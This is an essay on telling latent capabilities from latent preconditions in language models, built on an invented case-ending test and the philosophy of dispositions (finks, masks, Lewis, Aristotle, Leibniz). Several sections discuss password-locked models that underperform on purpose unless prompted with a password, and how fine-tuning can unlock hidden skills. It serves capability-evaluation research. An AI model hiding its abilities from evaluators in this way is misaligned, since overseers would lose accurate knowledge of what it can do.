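# Latent capabilities and latent preconditions: what a model can already do and what it is ready to learn

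## How do an unused capability and a readiness to acquire one differ?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a text. Developers and outside evaluators test these models to find out what they can do, and developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model. A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one. The model may have the ability but not show it under the conditions of the test. Or it may lack the ability, in which case its earlier training may still have prepared it to learn the task quickly. Philosophers have argued for decades over a similar problem with simpler objects, such as glasses that would break if dropped.

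An invented example can illustrate the difference. In an artificial language, each noun takes one of eight case endings, much as Latin and Finnish nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence. The right ending depends on a rule about the verb, which holds throughout the language, and on the noun's class, which is arbitrary. A noun's sound and meaning don't reveal its class, so a learner has to memorise the class of each noun, as a student of German has to memorise that the word for "table" is masculine. Each test question is a sentence with one ending missing and eight options for the gap, so random guessing gets 12.5% right on average.

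Three models take this test and each scores 12.5%. Model L ("locked") learned the language thoroughly, but its developers then trained it to answer at random unless the question comes with a password. Model P ("prepared") was never trained on the language. It learned another artificial language with the same verb rule but different words, so it cannot recognise the verbs in the test or identify the class of any noun. Model N is untrained.

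| Model | Training so far | Has the verb rule | Has the noun classes | Score | Score with the password |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | The test language, then the lock | Yes | Yes | 12.5% | High |
| P | Another language with the same rule | Yes | No | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| N | None | No | No | 12.5% | 12.5% |

L has a **latent capability**, meaning one the model already has but does not show under the test conditions used. P has a **latent precondition**, meaning internal structure that does not give the capability but reduces the training needed to acquire it. N has neither, but it could still learn the language from enough text, so a precondition only makes sense by comparison. P is prepared relative to N, for this task and for a particular way of training. If P and N needed the same number of examples, P's first language would not count as preparation.

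A longer test would not distinguish L, P and N, because it would only give a more exact estimate of how often each model picks the right ending under these conditions, and that frequency is the same for all three. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability may look exactly like an absent one to anyone who compares only observed behaviour. To tell the models apart, the evaluator has to change the input, change the model or look inside it.

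### Prompts, parameters and bits

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In N, they still have their random starting values. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions on an enormous body of text. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing.

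A prompt is the input a user gives the model. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so the response is useful evidence of what the model can already do. L's password is one fixed string that contains no information about any noun. If L answers correctly as soon as the password appears, the noun classes must already have been in its parameters.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the parameters by training the model further on a smaller and more specific set of data. An improvement after fine-tuning could therefore come from what the model already had or from the new data. Reinforcement learning also changes the parameters, but it does not require worked examples. The model produces outputs, and the training makes the rewarded ones more likely and the penalised ones less so. To learn a task this way, the model must sometimes produce an output that earns a reward. On single questions,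 N gets the right ending by luck one time in eight, which is enough to start from. If the task were to get twenty endings right in a row, N would succeed about once in a billion billion attempts, so in practice it would never be rewarded.

Activations are the intermediate results that a model computes, layer by layer, for a particular input, so unlike parameters they change from one question to the next. A researcher with access to the model can record them. She might find that L's activations still differ from one noun class to another while its answers are random. She might also find no such difference, if the lock takes effect before the model computes anything about the noun.

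Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong. Loss is a finer measure and uses the probability *p* that the model gave to the right answer:

loss = −log₂ *p*, in bits.

A uniform guess among eight options gives each a probability of 1/8, which is a loss of 3 bits. A model that has narrowed the options to four equally likely endings has a loss of 2 bits, and a model that is certain and right has a loss of zero. Confident mistakes produce a large loss, such as 6 bits when the model gives the right ending a probability of 1/64. Donoway and colleagues treat the same quantity as a code length, the number of bits needed to communicate the right answer to someone who has a copy of the model and its predictions.

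A model's loss can improve while its score stays the same. Suppose the probability it gives the right ending rises from 0.125 to 0.3, but it gives a wrong ending 0.4. If the evaluator counts the most likely ending as the answer, the model still gets the question wrong, even though its loss on that question has fallen from 3 bits to about 1.7. However, loss doesn't distinguish the three models at the start either. If each spreads its probability evenly over the eight endings, each has a loss of 3 bits per question.

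### What it takes to have a capability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built real versions of L in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. L is simpler because it guesses at random without the password. In their usage, a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if it would exhibit it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself provide the capability. In their example of translating single French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary.

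The dictionary test distinguishes L from P. A prompt that explained the verbs and listed the class of every noun might well bring P to a good score, but only by supplying the information P lacks. As Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, one good prompt proves that a model has a capability, but failed prompts can't prove that it lacks one, because there may be a better prompt that nobody has found.

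*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a rival definition, from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, that a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The two definitions agree on the running example, since P would fail however hard it tried. But "tried" is hard to apply, because when L answers at random, we can describe it either as not trying or as succeeding at a different task, the random answering that its last round of training instilled.

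A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to a vast range of texts, so strictly speaking even N could complete the whole test without a mistake. Asking what a model *could* output is therefore of limited use. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, instead propose accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice within a stated budget of sampling and optimisation. Training that makes behaviours within this set more reliable is elicitation, which gets a model to show a capability it already has. Training that enlarges the set is capability creation, which others call teaching. A higher score after training does not show by itself which of the two took place, since L, P and N might all reach 95% after enough fine-tuning on the language.

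### Capabilities as dispositions

These definitions all depend on what a model *would* do. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that a capability is a disposition, a property defined by what its bearer would do in given circumstances. A wine glass on a shelf, for example, is fragile even though nothing is happening to it, because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough. Saying that a model has mathematical capability is likewise a claim about the answers it would give, including answers to problems that nobody will ever set. Performance on a test is one manifestation of the capability, in a narrow range of circumstances.

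The account carries three commitments, which Voudouris and colleagues take over from the philosophical literature:

- **Causal basis.** The system must have properties that, together with properties of the circumstances, cause the response. For the glass these are its material and the force of the blow; for a model, its parameters and architecture and the problem in the prompt.
- **Gradedness.** Dispositions come in degrees. One material is more fragile than another, and a model's mathematical capability can be stronger or weaker.
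- **Comparability.** It makes sense to say that one system has more of a disposition than another, even if nobody has ever tested the two under identical conditions.

The causal basis matters most for L, P and N, because their answers are equally bad but their parameters differ. L's parameters contain the rule and the noun classes, P's contain only the rule, and N's contain neither. Both kinds of latency are graded, but on different scales. L might have learned all the nouns or only nine in ten, which would show in its score once somebody supplied the password. P's first language might share all or only part of the verb rule with the test language, which would show in how much training it saves.

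Measuring a disposition, on this view, means holding the system fixed, varying the circumstances systematically and recording how the probability of the response changes. Voudouris and colleagues write the result as *p*(*v* | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour *v* given the circumstances π and the system's properties θ. For arithmetic, π might cover the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The measurement is then the whole curve of probability against these features, or a point on it, such as the largest number of steps at which the model still succeeds reliably. The evaluator has to define the features before seeing the model's results, because otherwise "difficult" would just mean whatever the model gets wrong.

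They are scathing about the usual practice of reporting one average. They compare it to dipping eight crude indicators, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, into a cup of tea, finding that five react, and concluding that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. That figure tends to rise with the heat of the tea, but it also depends on which indicators happened to be available.

In this notation, the word "latent" covers two different cases. Supplying the password, which is a change in π, reveals L's capability. An evaluator who varied only the difficulty of the questions would get a flat line at 12.5% for L, just as for N. For P, no change in π is enough, short of supplying the vocabulary and the noun classes. P's readiness shows when θ changes, that is, in training, but the procedure holds θ fixed. As it stands, the account therefore covers latent capabilities but not latent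 preconditions. One could extend it by treating training as another circumstance, but this risks erasing the distinction between being able to do something and being able to learn it.

The evaluator must also settle which system she is measuring. A model inside a product with content filters is a different system from the model alone, and Voudouris and colleagues compare it to a glass in a protective box: the glass is as fragile as before, and it would be a mistake to credit it with the strength of the packaging. L is less tidy, because its lock sits in the same parameters as its knowledge of the language. (Philosophers discuss obstructions of this sort under the names of masks and finks.)

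*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Propensities are dispositions that vary with the incentives in a situation, while capabilities vary with the demands of the task.

### Why the difference matters

If the skill were a dangerous one, such as breaking into computer systems, instead of case endings, anyone with L's password would have it at once, with no data or training. People without the password may still be able to unlock the skill by fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long written answers, although a multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples.

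P has no such capability today, and somebody would still have to collect text in the new language and pay for the training. But an evaluator who assumes that P starts where N starts will overestimate how much training the skill requires. The error can be large. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion parameters on strings of matching brackets before training it on English. It reached the same loss on English with 33% fewer tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) than a model without this preparation. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) used formal logic instead, then discarded the parts of the model tied to the logical symbols so that no vocabulary could carry over. The model still reached 80% accuracy on a set of language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text, in a run of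 about 100 billion.

Such preparation is not guaranteed. Hu and colleagues found that training on random strings first made models worse at learning English later. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested training on bracket languages before English and five other European languages, and its subtitle says the method "Doesn't Always Help". We can find out whether a particular P is prepared for a particular task by training it on that task.

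Donoway and colleagues argue that this difference matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, while teaching a model a new one means overcoming a higher and more predictable information barrier. P doesn't fit neatly into either category. It faces a real barrier because it still has to learn the noun classes, but an evaluator who has only its score of 12.5% cannot tell how much lower that barrier is for P than for N.

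## What do masks and finks show about capabilities that do not appear?

Philosophers once had a simple account of dispositions, on which a glass is fragile just when it would break if somebody struck it. The general version, the simple conditional analysis, runs as follows:

*A thing x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s just when x would give r if it underwent s.*

Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed the simple conditional analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). Rudolf Carnap's earlier proposal covered only things that somebody had actually put in water. It gave a rule for deciding whether those things were soluble and left open whether anything else was.

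An evaluator who concludes from a failed test that a model lacks a capability relies on the same false analysis, with the test question as the stimulus and the right answer as the response. On this analysis, L, P and N all lack the capability because they all answer at chance level. The cases that refute the analysis correspond to different ways a test can mislead.

### Wires, packing and antidotes

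C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a machine, the electro-fink, which detects that a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live in time. Current would flow if a conductor touched this wire, so the simple analysis implies that the wire is live, but it is dead as long as nothing touches it. The machine can also run in reverse, cutting the power to a live wire whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Current would then not flow, even though the untouched wire is live.

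One objection to the reverse case is that if the wire stays live for a moment after contact, current flows and the disposition shows after all. The wire would have to go dead instantly, which would require a peculiar kind of causation. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, answers that many responses take time to complete. If the response is a current strong and long enough to electrocute someone, a fast circuit-breaker can interrupt it partway through, without any peculiar causation.

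A fink, then, gives a thing a disposition when the test comes, and a reverse fink takes one away. (Some later writers use "fink" mainly for the kind that takes away.)

Mark Johnston had described a different obstacle in 1992, which he called masking. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material would not break if somebody struck it. The packing stops the blow from having its usual effect but does not change the structure of the glass. In 1998, Alexander Bird called such obstacles antidotes, because a poison is still poisonous when the person who swallows it has an antidote.

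Handfield and Bird (2008), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, illustrate the difference between reverse finks and masks with a household fire that would burn the building down if it got too hot. A sprinkler that puts the fire out is a reverse fink, because it removes the fire's power to do harm. Steel plates that drop around the fireplace are a mask, because the fire burns as strongly as before. Handfield and Bird are willing to count firefighters who spray a burning building as both, because they soak the building, which takes away its disposition to burn, and also interrupt the burning.

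A mimic makes a thing respond as if it had a disposition that it lacks. In a story that Lewis credits to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but hardly because it is fragile. Another example, from Handfield and Bird, is an iron pot with a grenade attached.

| Interference | Disposition before the test | During the test | Response appears? |
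|---|---|---|---|
| Fink | Absent | The test brings it about | Yes |
| Reverse fink | Present | The test removes it | No |
| Mask | Present | It stays, but something blocks the response | No |
| Mimic | Absent | It stays absent, and something else produces the response | Yes |

### Lewis's repair

Martin concluded that nobody can explain dispositions in terms of anything simpler. Lewis thought this an overreaction and looked for a better conditional. His version, slightly simplified, is this:

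*x is disposed at time t to give r in response to s if and only if x has at t some intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of r.*

The property B is the causal basis, and each of the conditions on it excludes a particular kind of mistake.

A disposition must be *intrinsic*, meaning that it belongs to the thing itself and not to its surroundings, so exact duplicates share it. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who watches over one glass from a production line, ready to make it unbreakable the moment anyone strikes it. The glass would not break, but it is still fragile, because it is an exact duplicate of the other glasses on the line, which are fragile. Willie, by contrast, is a weakling and a pacifist with a very large brother who is strong and willing to fight. Anyone who picks a fight with Willie will get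 hurt, but it is his brother who is dangerous.

The thing must also *keep* B. A reverse fink would destroy this basis during the test, and Lewis asks us to suppose that it did not. If somebody struck the sorcerer's glass and its structure stayed the same, the glass would break. This is more far-fetched than supposing only that somebody strikes the glass, because in the story the structure would not survive. Lewis sees nothing wrong with that, since we reason about far-fetched suppositions all the time.

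Finally, B must be part of an *x-complete* cause, which includes every contributing property of x itself but may omit facts about the surroundings. Lewis added this clause to deal with a glass that has one property, B, but lacks another, B′, when breaking requires both. Suppose striking the glass would give it B′. The glass would break if struck, and B would be among the causes. But before the blow, the glass has only one of the two properties fragility requires, so it is not fragile.

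The analysis has to hold some of the glass's intrinsic properties fixed and let the others change when it is struck. Lewis rejects the shorter formula that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck *with its intrinsic character unchanged*, because a glass whose inner state could not change could not bend or vibrate, and so could not break.

### The trouble with masks

The repair works for Martin's wires but not for the packed glass, which keeps its structure throughout the blow and still doesn't break. Lewis's analysis therefore implies that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck. Most people would say that it is, and that someone packed it for that reason.

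Lewis handles the problem by specifying the stimulus and the response more fully. Poison is roughly a substance that kills if swallowed, but we really mean "swallowed without its antidote", so cases where an antidote prevents death are not exceptions. He deals with mimics by specifying that fragile things break by a certain direct and standard process, which excludes being broken by an angry man's hands. Not every disposition requires a direct process. HIV counts as a lethal virus even though other infections cause the deaths.

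Choi and Gundersen apply the same strategy to all four kinds of interference, and conclude that the simple analysis was right all along. On their view, the packed glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*, but not disposed to break when simply struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this uniform treatment in their favour, but notes a difficulty for Lewis if he says the same about masks. He argued that the sorcerer's glass is fragile because its duplicates are. An unpacked duplicate of the packed glass is disposed to break when struck, so by the same reasoning the packed glass should be too. Choi (2003), in *Improving bird's antidotes*, accordingly holds that the conditional analysis can survive Bird's cases, but not if we also assume that dispositions are intrinsic.

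Some philosophers also doubt that the stimulus can be fully specified. Turyn's *On dispositional masks* collects the objections. Stephen Mumford noted that infinitely many things can mask a disposition, so the list of exclusions never ends. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman observed that replacing the list with "in ideal conditions" makes the test too easy to pass, because even a sheet of paper, which is not fragile, would break if dropped in conditions ideal for its breaking. Turyn adds that if the laws of nature involve chance, even a complete description of the circumstances won't guarantee the response.

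Turyn argues that a mask need not block a response completely. Bubble wrap may only lower the chance that a glass breaks, and a lid on a cup of tea keeps in most of the heat but not all of it. Partial masking describes language models better than all-or-nothing masking does. In Greenblatt and colleagues' models, for instance, the lock hid only the difference between a strong model's performance and a weak one's.

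Manley and Wasserman propose instead that a thing is disposed to respond in certain conditions if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the situations that meet them. A packed glass counts as fragile by this test, because in most situations where somebody strikes it there is no packing. One objection, from the encyclopedia, is that nobody knows how to compare proportions among infinitely many possible situations. An evaluator can avoid this problem by sampling a few thousand prompts, but she still has to decide which prompts to sample from. L fails on nearly all the prompts that people might write, because hardly any contain its password, but it succeeds on nearly all the prompts of somebody who knows the password.

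### When the obstacle is part of the thing

Packing and antidotes come from outside the thing whose disposition they mask, but L's lock is in its parameters, so every exact copy of L has it too. Philosophers disagree about whether a thing can have a disposition and also an internal obstacle that stops it from showing. The answer determines whether L already has the capability or would gain it only if someone removed the lock.

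Handfield and Bird argue that an internal obstacle removes the disposition. Suppose Lewis's sorcerer enchants the glass in advance, so that its own structure would change when struck and keep it from breaking. They say this glass is not fragile. They also compare two people who drink milk. Joon's body does not make lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk, so he adds some to his drink, which masks his intolerance. Jim's body makes its own lactase. If internal masks were possible, we could equally say that Jim is lactose intolerant and has a built-in antidote, which would be strange to say of someone who digests milk normally.

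They also insist on specifying which object has the disposition. A pile of uranium above critical mass is disposed to melt down, even if a safety mechanism outside the pile drops boron rods into it when radiation rises. The larger system of uranium, rods and mechanism does not have that disposition.

Choi's argument rests on two tests that he suggests guide our judgements. *Unfinkable dispositions* (Handfield, 2008) sets them out. The first is whether the thing would respond if tested. The second is whether some exact duplicate, under the same laws of nature, clearly has the disposition. The glass with the watchful sorcerer fails the first test but passes the second, because an identical glass with no sorcerer nearby is clearly fragile. The enchanted glass fails both, since its duplicates share the enchantment. L also fails both, at least for questions without the password. Handfield explains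 that calling something fragile is a claim about its whole internal state. On this view, an internal "fink" is a change in the causal basis rather than an interference with it.

Randolph Clarke is the best-known advocate of the view that the obstacles can be internal. In one of his examples, a strong man acquires a property that drains his strength whenever he touches something heavy. In another, from his own childhood, Clarke broke clear of the defenders in a game of American football, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. He says he was able to score, but his tendency to drop the ball masked the ability. Choi would say instead that the boy's ability works only some of the time, just as a fair coin is disposed to land heads in half of its tosses. Turyn agrees with Choi about the football but thinks that drunkenness, an internal state that interferes with many abilities, is harder to explain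 away.

Lewis also accepts internal obstacles. On his analysis, a glass can be disposed both to break when struck and not to break when struck, if the blow would remove the basis for breaking. Ashwell (2010), in *Superficial dispositionalism*, argues that anyone who believes in finks and masks should accept internal ones. She also raises a worry about the opposing view, on which a thing with an internal protective mechanism lacks the dangerous disposition, because the mechanism would then seem to have nothing to protect against.

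Choi replies that Clarke's view allows far too many dispositions. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that makes other metals rust, but it forms a protective layer of oxide. On Clarke's view, aluminium would be disposed to rust and would mask its own disposition. Similarly, a healthy bird has weight, so it would be disposed to fall out of the sky, and its ability to fly would be the mask. If Clarke wants to accept the strong man as an example but reject aluminium, he needs a principle that separates them.

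Handfield and Bird discuss Michael Fara's proposal that an obstacle masks a disposition only if the obstacle is temporary. A man who gets stomach ache from lemons still has that disposition after drinking milk that protects him for an hour, but loses it after an operation that permanently fixes his digestion. By this standard, an instruction in the prompt to answer at random would only mask a model's knowledge. L's lock looks more like the operation, since it lasts until somebody retrains the model.

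Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, focuses instead on the circumstances in which a disposition operates. A metallurgist drops metal rods at 10 to 20 degrees above absolute zero and sorts them by whether they are disposed to break. A rod that counts as disposed to break in her laboratory would not count as disposed to break in her kitchen. Both classifications can be correct, because "disposed to break when dropped" does not pick out one property until the circumstances are specified. For Kittle, two opposed dispositions exclude each other if two conditions hold: their circumstances are the same or one set includes the other, and each disposition would have to produce its response nearly every time. In these terms, L is disposed to answer correctly when the question comes with the password and to guess when it comes without it, and the two sets of circumstances don't overlap.

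*On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions* (Tugby 2016) considers what happens when someone removes the obstacle to a disposition. Its example is a robot called Batfink, which carries enough charge to kill anyone who touches it but has a modulator that disconnects the battery on contact. Without the modulator, the robot is lethal. If it acquired the disposition to electrocute only when the modulator was removed, something must have supplied that disposition, but the only change is that the modulator is gone. Tugby thinks an absence cannot supply a disposition, so the robot must have had it already. He derives a test with two conditions: the object has a part that we would ordinarily think confers the disposition, and someone could remove the obstacle without making any other positive change. Aluminium fails the test, because anything that stopped forming the oxide would no longer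 be aluminium. Tugby accepts that the bird is disposed to fall, which is why it has to work so hard to stay up.

Tugby's test is the most useful of these for evaluators because it separates a model that only has to lose something from one that has to gain something. But it is harder to apply to a neural network than to a robot. An engineer can unscrew a robot's modulator, while a network's lock may be spread over millions of parameters. Training raises some parameters and lowers others, and neither change is obviously a removal. Experiments with locked models can test whether real locks can be removed cleanly.

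The password makes L a stronger case than Clarke's strong man. Even Handfield and Bird could agree that L is disposed to answer correctly when asked with the password, since it does so with its parameters unchanged. The dispute matters more for a variant of L whose lock no prompt can open. For Handfield and Bird, this variant lacks the capability and would gain it if someone removed the lock, whereas for Tugby it already has the capability. Both sides would expect the same behaviour once the lock was gone. An evaluator who sides with Handfield and Bird therefore needs to know how hard the lock is to remove before she can treat "lacks the capability" as reassuring.

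Handfield and Bird raise a further objection, which they call the privileging problem. If a thing can have opposite dispositions, we need a reason to count one of them as what it can really do. Their example is addition. Someone who forgets to carry a digit would have one disposition to give the right sum and another to give the wrong one, and we need to explain why only the first shows which rule he follows. The problem has a fairly good answer for L. Any of the three models can guess at random, but getting the endings right across the whole language requires the noun classes, and no model has those by accident.

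### Which interference affects which model?

None of these philosophers discusses locked models or fine-tuning. Applying their cases to L and P is an argument by analogy, which could fail even if they are right about wires and glasses.

L's lock is best understood as a mask. Lewis requires a basis that exists before the test begins, and L has one in its parameters. L keeps the verb rule and the noun classes throughout the test but still guesses, just as the packed glass keeps its structure but doesn't break. Giving the password removes the mask, as unpacking the glass does.

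For P, the danger is that fine-tuning acts as a fink and creates the capability it was meant to reveal. An evaluator who worries about hidden capabilities may fine-tune a model before she questions it, hoping to break any lock. Suppose she trains P on several thousand sentences of the test language and it then scores 95%. If she reports that P knew the language all along, she is wrong, because her training sentences supplied the noun classes. She makes the same mistake as someone who touches Martin's dead wire with a conductor, sees the current flow and reports that the wire was live.

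Lewis's glass with B but not B′ is an even closer match for P, with the verb rule as B and the noun classes as B′. After fine-tuning, the verb rule is one of the causes of P's right answers, and a researcher who found it inside P would be correct to say that it was there before the training. But it is not a complete cause as far as P's own properties are concerned, because the answers also depend on noun classes that P did not have before the training. P therefore did not have the capability before fine-tuning, because it had only part of the basis.

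A test that damages the model can act as a reverse fink. Suppose the evaluator fine-tunes L on a small batch of carelessly labelled sentences, and the training opens the lock but overwrites most of the noun classes. L still scores close to 12.5%, and she wrongly concludes that it had no hidden capability. Deleting the parts of the network that seem to contain the lock could also erase noun classes if those parts help to store them. Mimics are more familiar, as when the right ending always comes first among the eight options and a model that always picks the first option gets full marks without knowing any of the nouns.

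### Retention when the test changes the model

Lewis asks what would happen if the thing underwent the test and kept B. This is easy to suppose when the test is a prompt, because L keeps B anyway. When the test is fine-tuning, it depends on how we describe B. If B is the exact list of L's parameter values, the supposition contradicts itself, since fine-tuning changes those values. The glass that must not change inside at all raises a similar problem, because holding everything fixed rules out the process we want to ask about.

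Defining B more broadly, as the property of storing the verb rule and the class of every noun, avoids the contradiction. L can keep this property while many of its parameters change. The retention clause then gives a sensible result for the careless fine-tuning, because L would have scored well if its noun classes had survived the training that opened the lock. The evaluator can't observe this directly, but she can approximate it by repeating the test on a fresh copy with cleaner data and smaller parameter changes.

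The requirement of an x-complete cause is harder to satisfy. Before the fine-tuning, L had the noun classes but no open route from them to its answers. If the open route counts as one of L's properties, then fine-tuning gave L a missing B′, just as it did for P, and Lewis's analysis puts the two models in the same category. Tugby could object that the absence of a lock is merely negative, since he holds that only positive features are causally relevant, but Lewis can't, because he allows negative properties in a causal basis.

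To tell L and P apart under fine-tuning, we therefore need to know what the training added. For a language model, part of what training adds is information. If a thousand nouns fall into eight equally common classes, P has to learn three bits per noun, or 3,000 bits about the nouns alone. L already has this information, and unlocking it could in principle require very little more.

The comparison with Martin's wire fails in several ways. His machine acts while the conductor touches the wire, but fine-tuning is a separate step before the questions. Anyone who asks P a question without training it first gets a guess, so P is not a counterexample to the simple analysis if the stimulus is a question. P resembles the dead wire only when the evaluator includes training in her test and then takes the result to describe the untrained model.

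A wire that becomes live is still the same wire, but after fine-tuning, the old and new parameters can exist side by side, so it is natural to speak of two models. On Voudouris and colleagues' account, a score after fine-tuning belongs to the new model. We could instead say that the original model, P, has changed, but this would not help the evaluator, who wanted to know what P could do before fine-tuning.

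Martin's story also has no counterpart to the difference between P and N. His wire is either live or dead, depending on the machine, whereas P and N can both reach 95% with fine-tuning and differ only in how much they need. The idea of a fink explains why P's success after training does not prove that P had the capability before training. It does not explain how close P was to having it, which would require something like a disposition to acquire a disposition.

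A philosopher with a single glass usually has to imagine Choi's duplicates, but an evaluator with a model's parameters can make exact copies. She can question one copy, fine-tune a second and remove parts of a third without changing the original.

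## When does being able to learn something count as being able to do it?

The word "can" covers both a skill and the aptitude for acquiring it. Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, separates the two with the example of grammar. Every human is a potential knower of grammar, because humans are the kind of creature that can learn it. Someone who has studied grammar is a potential knower in another sense, because she can use her knowledge whenever she likes, as long as nothing external prevents her. Only someone who is using that knowledge, for instance to recognise a letter A, is an actual knower.

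The beginner has to change through instruction, passing repeatedly from one state to its opposite, before she can use knowledge of grammar, while the grammarian already has that knowledge and only has to start using it. Aristotle doubts that the grammarian's step is an alteration, and thinks it absurd to say that building a house alters the builder. Bowin, in *Aristotle on 'First Transitions' in De Anima II 5*, calls steps like the beginner's "first transitions". At the end of De Anima II 5, Aristotle says that we can say of a boy or of a grown man that he may become a general, but we mean different things.

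L is like the grammarian, since the password lets it use the noun classes without changing any parameter. P and N are like the beginner. The match is imperfect because Aristotle's grammarian is free of *external* obstacles, while L's lock is internal. If fine-tuning opens the lock, L's parameters change even though it already had the knowledge. An evaluator therefore can't tell which of Aristotle's two steps a model has taken just by checking whether its parameters changed.

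### Dispositions to acquire dispositions

C. D. Broad gave the idea of levels a more general form in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He describes a ring of elastic steel wire that springs back into a circle after being squeezed, which he calls a first-order causal characteristic, *p*₁. Heating the ring and cooling it in a certain way replaces *p*₁ with *p*₂, the characteristic of staying in whatever shape it is squeezed into. While the ring is still springy, it also has a second-order characteristic, *p*₁₂, which is that this treatment would change it in this way. Heating the ring again, hammering it and cooling it suitably can reverse the change, so it also has *p*₂₁. Some changes have no known reverse, such as an organism's loss of its vital responses after a good dose of arsenic.

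In Broad's terms, L has a first-order disposition to answer correctly when given the password, while P has only a second-order disposition to become able to answer after training. But the order depends on which response we ask about. L also has only a second-order disposition to answer correctly *without* the password, because someone would have to retrain it first. The order of the disposition therefore distinguishes L from P only for someone who has the password. For anyone else, both models need training, and they differ in what that training has to supply.

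Broad thought that minds start out mainly with powers to acquire other powers. A baby can't talk or reason but can become able to do both. He saw little like this in material things. N, an untrained network, is a closer analogy than anything he could have known in 1925, because it can do almost nothing except learn.

Barbara Vetter's book *Potentiality* (2015) extends the series of levels without limit. Wang explains in *Potentiality, modality, and time* (2020) that Vetter can't play the violin but could learn to, so she has an iterated potentiality to play, meaning a potentiality to acquire a potentiality. A teacher who could help her learn adds a further level.

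P and N both have an iterated potentiality to get the case endings right, so the levels do not distinguish them. Degrees of potentiality might. On Vetter's view, a champagne glass, a tumbler and a diamond all have the potentiality to break, but to different degrees. We call the glass fragile but not the diamond because only the glass meets the threshold for the word "fragile", which shifts with the context. P could have the potentiality to learn the language to a higher degree than N, just as the champagne glass breaks more easily than the tumbler.

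### Locke's objection and the random network

Vetter uses iterated potentialities to explain all possibility, however remote. On this theory, something is possible if some object has an iterated potentiality for it. Wang discusses whether humans could have had three legs. For Vetter, that would require our pre-human ancestors to have had an iterated potentiality to have three-legged human descendants. This may be a good theory of possibility, but if an evaluator counted iterated potentialities as capabilities, N would already have every skill that any amount of training could give it.

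In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke argued against philosophers who held that people are born knowing certain truths. Children plainly aren't aware of these truths, so a defender might say that people are born with the capacity to know them. Locke replied that people have the capacity to know every truth they ever come to know. If the capacity were enough, all their knowledge would be innate, and calling a truth innate would not distinguish it from anything else they know.

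Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered Locke in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written in the early 1700s but not published until 1765. He agreed that a bare capacity is not enough, and compared the mind to a block of marble. A uniform block could become any statue, so no particular statue is in it. But if veins in the marble marked out the shape of Hercules rather than other shapes, Hercules would in a way be innate in the block, though a sculptor would still have to uncover the veins and polish them.

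This reply separates P from N, because P has a verb rule that N lacks, and that rule is like a vein in the block. It separates L from P less well, because Leibniz's example covers both. If the veins trace the whole figure, the sculptor only has to remove stone, and the block is like L. If they only make some shapes easier to carve than others, she has to decide the rest herself, and the block is like P.

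A machine learning result makes even the uniform block look problematic. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues took networks with random weights, the parameters that set the strength of each connection, and never changed them. They scored each connection, adjusted the scores using labelled photographs, and kept only the highest-scoring connections in each layer. In a large random network, they found a subnetwork that classified photographs about as accurately as ResNet-34, a standard network with trained weights.

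One could say that the skill was there from the start, hidden by the surplus connections. Part of Tugby's test for internal obstacles is whether someone could release the disposition by removing something and changing nothing else positive. Deleting connections is pure removal, so an evaluator who relied on this part of the test would have to say that a random network can already classify photographs.

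Some arithmetic with the noun classes shows what is wrong with that description. Suppose that each way of deleting connections from N leaves a subnetwork that sorts the thousand nouns into the eight classes at random, independently of the others. The chance that a given subnetwork gets every noun right is 1 in 8¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 2³⁰⁰⁰. Three thousand connections, each of which can be kept or deleted, give 2³⁰⁰⁰ subnetworks, and with a few more connections at least one subnetwork almost certainly gets every noun right. But specifying which one takes about 3,000 bits, the same as specifying the list of noun classes itself. N has the right subnetwork only in the sense that a library of all possible lists has the right list, because only someone who already knew the noun classes could pick it out.

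Real subnetworks overlap and share weights, so the calculation is only an illustration. But in the experiment too, which connections were deleted depended on the labelled photographs, so deleting them was a way of training the network.

### Which facts stay fixed?

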